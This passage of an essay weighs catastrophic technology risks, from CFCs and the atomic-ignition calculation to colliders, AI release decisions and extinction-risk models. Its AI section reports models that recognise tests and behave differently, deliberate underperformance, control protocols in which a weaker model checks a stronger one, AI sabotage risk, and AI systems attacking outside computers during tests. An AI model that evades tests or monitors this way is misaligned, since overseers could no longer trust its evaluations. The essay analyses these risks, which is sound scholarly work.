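Neither laboratory tests nor a small trial would have revealed the danger of CFCs in 1930. No laboratory would have tested for harm to the ozone layer, and a trial in one city would have shown only that the refrigerators were safe. Scientists discovered the danger only after decades of use, and the CFCs already in the air could not be removed.

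"No news is good news" is also misleading when harms are slow to appear. Suppose an official in 1930 had put the chance of a hidden disaster from CFCs at 20%, and had assumed, as Acemoglu and Lensman do for AI, that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. By 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their warning, 44 years without bad news would have lowered the official's estimate to under 3%. An official who had expected such harms to take a century would still have put it at about 14%. How quickly people should become reassured depends on how long the harm would take to appear, and they don't know that for a harm nobody has thought of.

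When people can learn nothing useful in time, either by waiting or by using the technology, quasi-option value disappears and they face an ordinary gamble. In Gans's example with a 15% chance of harm, full adoption would be better if the damage were below about 6.7 times the benefit, and no adoption would be better above that. A temporary pause would have no advantage over either. Someone who wants to delay a technology because of unknown dangers therefore has to explain what people will know at the end of the delay that they don't know now. That could be a better way to detect problems or a way to reverse the deployment, even if people still can't predict the harm.

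### Why neither model fits extinction

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster does great damage, but the economy continues and the sectors that can switch back to the old technology do so. The model treats each unit of damage as one unit of lost consumption, however large the total. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk, since losing everything is different from losing a large amount many times over. Their numerical example takes its starting probability of disaster from a survey about existential risk, but it assumes damage of at most five times a sector's output.

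The model's way of learning also fails. If nobody has switched on a machine that would kill everyone, a year without disaster is no evidence that the machine is safe. Such years can count as evidence against the risk of extinction only if the machine is running or people are studying it in a way that would reveal the danger.

Gans's model doesn't fit extinction risks any better. In the model, early use is beneficial because people can discover a harm in the first period and avoid it in the second, but extinction would leave no second period. Partial adoption doesn't help either if a single copy of the technology could cause the disaster, because the damage wouldn't be proportional to the share adopted.

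Other models include extinction directly. Acemoglu and Lensman describe one by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether people should use AI in this model depends heavily on how much they dislike risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. Bostrom models when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

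Quasi-option value still applies to extinction if people can learn about the danger without causing the disaster, for example from a near miss, an experiment on a weaker system or a calculation.

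## Can a calculation or a test show that a technology will not destroy everything?

People can sometimes work out beforehand whether a machine would kill everyone. Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, did this in 1942, three years before they exploded one.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and can release energy. If the first reactions heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, fusion would spread through the whole atmosphere.

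Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, did the calculation and concluded that it could not happen. Serber (1992) recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer* that it was "a question only for a few hours", while according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe took one hour.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a secret report. It has these steps:

1. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses.
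2. Nitrogen is the main danger, because it is the most common gas in air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen.
3. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei.
4. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.
5. At every temperature, the X-rays remove energy faster than fusion can supply it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release as much useful energy as the worst plausible one. The energy losses were still larger than the gains. The margin was smallest at about 116 billion degrees, where the losses were 1.6 times the gains.

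No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. Fusing nitrogen releases fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller hot region would lose most of its energy to the cold air around it. By a rough calculation, heating only the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 116 billion degrees would require fissioning all of the atoms in more than 1,000 tonnes of plutonium, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms.

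Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless ended by mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### How settled was the question in July 1945?

The report that called for further work is dated 14 August 1946, 13 months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes that call and writes that the project went ahead despite it, but nobody could have ignored it in 1945. A weaker version of his point still holds, because the people who approved the test are unlikely to have had better evidence than the three physicists had a year later.

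In an interview reproduced in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, Bethe says he was completely certain that ignition would not happen and did not even think about it at the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), however, argue in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody could call ignition impossible without measured reaction rates. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But he was trying to show that a hydrogen bomb would be safe to test, so he had a reason to stress how much more certain he had become.

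A worst-case assumption covers every true value below it, so the missing measurements are less important than they seem. According to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the rates in the early 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were wanted.

A worst-case assumption can't cover a process that nobody has thought of. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist, warned Bethe in 1946, before the first underwater test, that even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood gave a more general answer by calculating what it would take to make a planet's air or oceans burn. Igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen,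 as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest ever tested.

The often-repeated claim that the Manhattan Project's leaders accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project unless the calculated chance was below that figure. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's words in it are nearly identical to passages in Compton's 1956 memoir. Bethe denied that such a figure had ever existed and said that Compton had not seen the calculations.

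The physics also doesn't support the figure of three in a million. The energy-balance argument gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, from which no probability follows. The figure could only have been somebody's estimate of the chance that the argument was wrong.

### Castle Bravo

A later calculation at Los Alamos underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States detonated the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the explosion produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died six months later.

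The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, but they treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as almost inert. In fact, a fast enough neutron can split it:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction made extra tritium (³H) and left a neutron free to cause more reactions.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks a record of one right and one wrong is too poor to stake humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%.

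The Bravo designers, though, were trying to predict the most likely yield, while the physicists who studied the atmosphere were looking for the worst possible case. An error as large as Bravo's would not have made ignition possible at any temperature a bomb could produce. According to the laboratory's own 1947 history, energy losses were 60 times energy gains even at about 35 billion degrees, 100 times the temperature the physicists thought a hydrogen bomb needed to start burning.

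Bravo is better evidence that experts can leave a reaction off their list. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the report on the atmosphere also omitted one, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction can't ignite the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

### Particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State opened the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Newspapers asked whether it could destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to examine three possibilities. The collisions might create a black hole, trigger a change in the state of empty space that would spread at almost the speed of light,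 or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The four physicists gave theoretical reasons for rejecting all three. They also had a kind of evidence that the Manhattan Project lacked. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years with energies as high as the collider's without destroying it.

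At about the same time, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent criticised such reassurances in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With six billion people alive, a chance of one in 50 million would mean 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that the laboratories would need to show a risk of no more than about one in 10^15 a year to be as strict as existing rules on radiation, even if they gave no weight to future generations.

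The figures are upper limits, so Kent was not claiming that RHIC would kill 120 people, and the true risk could be zero. The Brookhaven physicists also relied mainly on theory. Kent's criticism is that "below one in 50 million" sounds safe only if one forgets to multiply it by the world's population.

A 2008 review for CERN, the European physics laboratory, estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already caused the equivalent of the collisions in about 100,000 entire research programmes at its Large Hadron Collider. But particles made by cosmic rays fly through the Earth at high speed, whereas some made in the collider's head-on collisions might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this difference for black holes by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even the fast ones. Such stars have survived for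 billions of years.

Using stars as evidence also avoids a selection effect. The Earth's own survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if cosmic rays usually destroyed planets, anyone considering the question would live on a planet that had survived.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The conclusions of the collider reviews and the report on the atmosphere depend on their reasoning being correct. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that when a reported risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter much more than the reported figure.

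Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the risk. The total is about 100 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from that possibility. Reducing the reported risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

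A calculation can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory or in its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was probably less than 100 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His arithmetic was fine, but he assumed that heat travels through the Earth only by conduction, as it would through solid rock.

One objection to the formula is that P(X | not A) is largely a guess. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the technology dangerous, just as a wrong proof that a bridge is safe does not weaken the bridge. The result depends heavily on this guess, as the table shows for a reported risk of one in a billion:

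| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 million |

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg can accept this. Their formula shows only that nobody should believe a figure of one in a billion just because a calculation produced it, not that colliders are dangerous. People also need a reason to think the technology would be safe even if the calculation were wrong.

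The last row shows how a second argument can help. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two calculations that rely on the same theory are not independent, because an error in the theory could affect both. For colliders, the theoretical argument and the argument from the survival of dense stars are nearly independent.

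### Why AI is harder

Bethe had a well-tested theory of nuclear forces, and he knew what quantity to calculate and which values would mean safety. AI researchers have no comparable theory that would let them calculate from a model's weights what it will do in every new situation. They also have no natural precedent like cosmic rays, which had already produced the kind of collisions that the colliders would produce.

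Developers therefore depend on tests. Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without help, and called for further research, much as the Los Alamos physicists had. Häggström makes three objections to this kind of testing as part of a wider argument that the companies are acting immorally.

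His first objection is that no finite set of tests can cover every situation in which a model will be used. Users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. Tests of aircraft and medicines have the same limit, and tests easily miss rare failures, as in the painkiller example. If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would have happened about 2,500 times a day.

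The second objection is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Testers could then trust the results only if they already knew that the model was not deceiving them. Häggström calls such testing circular and, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far, because how useful the tests are depends on how likely deception is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and tests catch 95% of dangerous models that don't hide the danger. A model that passes then has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If half of all dangerous models could hide the danger perfectly, that chance would be 5.5%, about ten times higher but still below the original 10%. The tests would be useless only if every dangerous model could evade them.

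OpenAI revised its testing rules in April 2025 and listed deliberate underperformance in tests as a subject for research rather than a danger it regularly tests for. Häggström reads this as close to an admission that the present approach does not work. OpenAI could also just be honest that a method is not ready.

Häggström also objects that developers have to run a model to test it. A model that is very good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers. In 2026, AI systems attacked outside computers during tests.

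### How developers reply

Besides testing a model's ordinary performance, developers can train it to do a dangerous task as well as possible. If it still fails, its intentions matter less. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models they had trained to hide an ability. Further training on a few good examples often brought the ability out. Training was less reliable without good examples, which may be unavailable for tasks that people can't do well.

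Researchers can also look inside a model. In 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent awareness of being tested, and the model then behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This is evidence that ordinary tests can make a model look better than it is, and that researchers can partly measure the difference.

In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues instead treated a capable model as if it were trying to cause harm, and tested whether safeguards would stop it. One safeguard was to have a weaker but more trustworthy model check the capable model's work. People played the attacker, so the results apply only if the real model is no better at finding weaknesses than they were.

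### System cards and safety cases

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic concluded that the model could not fully do the job of a junior AI researcher. It conceded that most of the automated tests could no longer rule out this ability, because the model had done so well on them. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the model well, but a survey of a company's own staff is much weaker evidence than a physical limit.

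Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. The report called this risk very low but not negligible, and gave no number. In April 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's best behaved so far by almost every measure, but probably also its riskiest in this respect. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and people give it harder tasks and more freedom.

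Some researchers want developers to go further and write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

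The first argument most resembles the one about the atmosphere, but developers can no longer use it as models improve. The others depend on knowledge that researchers don't yet have. In 2024, Mikita Balesni and colleagues worked out how a developer might argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe by secretly pursuing its own goals. They acknowledged that many of the argument's assumptions had not yet been confidently met.

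A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for over 30 years.

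Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula applies here with larger numbers. Suppose a developer's safety case gives a one in a million risk of catastrophe, but the argument has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000. More tests of the same kind would do little to reduce it, because the same flaw could affect them all. Limits on what the model can access would help more, provided they still worked if the tests had missed something.

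## How large a risk to everyone is worth taking, and who may take it?

Even a perfect safety calculation gives only a probability of disaster. Somebody still has to decide whether it is low enough, and whether they have the right to decide for everyone else.

Häggström introduces both problems with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. For a passenger who expects to live another 40 years, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of about 146 days of life, far more than the five minutes saved.

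Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He lists three ways in which the comparison fails:

- The passengers know the chance of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of releasing an AI system.
- GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but a disaster could kill eight billion people instead of four.
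- The driver asks his passengers for permission. Altman had asked very few of the people he might put at risk, or perhaps none.

Häggström thinks all three differences mean that Altman should be more careful than the driver. The second could justify either more or less caution, because both the danger and the benefits are larger. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, a 1% risk might be worth taking.

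OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and no such disaster followed. That is weak evidence that the risk was small, because even a 1% chance of disaster would nearly always have the same outcome.

### The Faust parameter

Nobody can avoid creating some risk to humanity. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to a chance of one in 10^30. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses.

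In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions". He says it might be as high as 2%. The name refers to Faust, the scholar in German legend who sold his soul for knowledge. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk at which a person would want to halt AI development.

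Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, separately put the chance at about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He may have changed his mind since. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone. In a later post about their book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and should at least update his views.

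Häggström doesn't give an exact limit of his own, but he puts it far below the present risk, which he estimates at 10% or more. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

A person's limit depends on how much better they expect life to become. Suppose someone cares only about their own life and counts death as zero. If success would make their life k times as good, and failure would kill them with probability x, the gamble is worth taking when

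(1 − x)k > 1, or x < 1 − 1/k

Someone who expects life to become twice as good should accept any risk below 50%. A 2% limit makes sense for someone who expects life to become only about 2% better, or who cares about more than their own survival.

### One release or many?

If Altman accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5, Häggström argues, he would presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies could do the same for their own models. If the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in n releases is

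1 − 0.98^n

If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the cumulative risk is 18% after 10 releases and passes 50% at the 35th. To keep the total below 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be below about 1 in 1,700.

The risks are probably not independent. If the 2% reflected a single doubt about all the models, such as whether a shared safety method works, the total risk could be as low as 2%. But later models are more capable, so each may be more dangerous than the last. Either way, limiting the danger to humanity requires a limit on the total risk. No company can enforce one alone, because its competitors' releases also add to the total.

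### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as many critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so refusing to build it also risks lives.

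In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. With it, their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be two thirds.

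At a 97% risk, launching and never launching give the same average number of years, but with a launch nearly all of that average comes from a 3% chance of an extremely long life. Bostrom does not claim that this risk is acceptable, and he points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. In later versions of the model, he therefore counts each extra year as worth a little less than the one before, which favors more caution but doesn't change the overall pattern.

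### How long should people wait?

Bostrom's next model allows people to delay the launch while researchers make it safer. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (0.07%). The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

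years. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive when it happens, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years they can expect afterwards.

Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

People should launch at that point, or at once if the risk is already lower. The table applies this formula to two starting risks:

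| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The wait is short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and when it improves very fast, because the work is soon done. Many of the risks at launch are far above Aaronson's 2%.

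Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the real system and use it to help with the research. He assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years after developers have such a system but before they fully deploy it. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that stage sooner.

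He also models safety tests during the pause. Developers then do better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress at the end, which Bostrom assumes but nobody has observed. It also requires developers to stop just when the technology is most valuable. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, but he acknowledges that any lead at present is just months long. Studying a finished system can also be dangerous.

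Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, leaves future generations to later work, and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström finds these caveats inadequate. He fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally, and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first. His complaint about how people may use the paper is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

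### Jones's growth model

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal the following year, asks how much risk that would justify. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might kill everyone. It should continue as long as

v < g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

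If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5 and society should never start. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, which would make people 57% richer and carry a 4% chance of extinction.

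Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction, which society takes when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the highest risks society should accept:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
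| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference when γ is 2 or more, because welfare then has an upper limit. When γ is 2, unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today, and ordinary growth would eventually bring part of that improvement anyway.

Longer life makes much more difference than wealth to how much risk is worth taking, because extra years lose their value more slowly. Bostrom's figure for how fast they lose value is only 0.26, which he takes from health economics. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Both find that large risks can be worth taking for much longer lives, and Jones finds that wealth alone justifies only small risks unless γ is close to 1. Economists usually assume that γ is above 1 for consumption.

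### Would people live that much longer?

The strongest part of the case for taking a large risk is also speculative, because nobody has shown that ageing can be reversed. Bostrom's threshold remains high even if success is doubtful. If a launch that didn't kill everyone had only a 10% chance of extending life expectancy to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77%. With a 1% chance, the threshold would still be 25%. But it stays this high only because a small chance of an enormous gain dominates the average. Häggström worries about the same kind of reasoning when it is applied to a small chance of an enormous loss.

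People might also extend their lives without superintelligence, for example with AI systems that do only medical research. Bostrom accepts that this could justify delaying superintelligence for much longer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate by 90%, the wait under his formula would lengthen from about 9 years to 32, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 1.7%.

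### Who gains and who loses?

An average also hides differences between people. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, an 85-year-old with six years left should want to launch at once, while someone with 65 years left should want to wait about 13 years. The gap is probably wider in reality, because the formula assumes a constant yearly risk of death, and most young people face very little risk for decades.

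Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain. This assumes that they would receive the benefits. If only one person in 100 got the life-extending treatment, a calculation based on the average would still justify any risk below 25%, but the other 99 would risk death and gain nothing.

Both models also equate a risk of killing everyone with the certain death of a fraction of the population. In Bostrom's, a one in three chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen third of humanity. Most people would call it mass murder to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer. A defender could reply that deliberately killing people is different from allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead. But extinction would also prevent all future human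 history, as Parfit argued. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases differently, and that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

### Future generations

Leaving out future people has a large effect on the result. Suppose a person values humanity's future as much as F extra years of their own life. A launch is then worthwhile when

(1 − x)(1,400 + F) > 40 + F, or x < 1,360/(1,400 + F)

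The threshold falls from 97% to 49% if F is 1,400, and to 9% if F is 14,000. Bostrom's earlier estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth is 1.25 million for each person now alive. If each of those lives lasted 73 years and counted fully, the threshold would be about 1 in 67,000.

This calculation assumes that superintelligence would do nothing for future people. If it also lengthened their lives, counting them could raise the threshold. In one of Jones's examples, a society that gives more weight to the future should accept a risk of over 90% if AI would halve the death rate. But he holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a larger population. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people at once, longer lives would mean fewer births, and most of this effect would disappear.

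Counting future generations gives a stronger reason to delay superintelligence than to give it up for ever. If people could live on Earth for another billion years, a century's delay would take up one ten-millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million, provided it didn't create an equal danger of its own. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

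Bostrom now replies that governments spend far more on people alive today than on distant generations. That may be true, but people can care about humanity's survival without valuing every future life equally. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. If people want humanity to continue after they die, a model of their interests should include that wish.

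### Who may take the risk?

Heart surgery endangers only the patient, who can refuse it, but nobody could opt out of a failed launch of superintelligence. Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all.

The medical rule is hard to apply to whole populations. It gives one non-expert, the patient, a veto over treatment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that this can't work for engineering projects, which affect many people at once. If a project affects 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 1 in 23,000. Giving each of eight billion people a veto would block almost anything that affected everyone. Hansson also objects to calling a weaker procedure "informed consent", because some people would still face the risk against their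 will.

A universal veto could also block a decision to wait, since someone with a fatal illness might refuse a pause that delayed a cure. One answer is that people need permission to endanger others but not to leave a technology unbuilt. That distinction is plausible when a company decides for itself whether to build, but less so when a government forbids others to build, because the government is then imposing a burden too.

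Collective authorisation is a weaker requirement. Häggström asks for the consent of a "solid majority" of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. No country has held such an election, and there is no world electorate. A vote in the United States would cover about 4% of the people at risk. An international treaty would cover many more, but some of its signatories would not be democracies. Children and future generations would have no vote, so somebody would have to represent their interests.

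People who propose to alter the climate deliberately face a similar problem. *Consenting to Geoengineering*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, quotes the Oxford Principles, guidelines under which researchers should, wherever possible, notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. An AI company could notify and consult people today. Outsiders could then challenge its reasoning before a release, as nobody outside the secret Manhattan Project could before the Trinity test, but the company would still make the decision.

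A majority could not give informed consent to a particular probability of extinction, because nobody can calculate that probability reliably. It could authorise a public body to decide what evidence developers must provide, set a limit on the total risk from all releases, and stop any release that would exceed that limit. Voters would need a way to withdraw that authority, since later systems may be more dangerous than any they had in mind when they granted it.

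## Does the precautionary principle give usable advice?

A public body that can stop a dangerous technology needs a rule for deciding when to do so. Many treaties and laws rely on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that all allow action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. Some versions demand much more than others.

### What each version demands

Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decide that a measure costs too much or that the threat is too small.

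In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The threat does not have to be serious or irreversible. Whoever proposes the activity has the burden of proof, and the people deciding must consider all the alternatives, including no action.

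The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this. It states that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand the possible harm.

In 1930 neither the Rio version nor the Wingspread version would have stopped CFCs, because nobody had identified a threat. The strictest version might have stopped them, along with nearly every other new chemical.

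### Jonas on the bad prognosis

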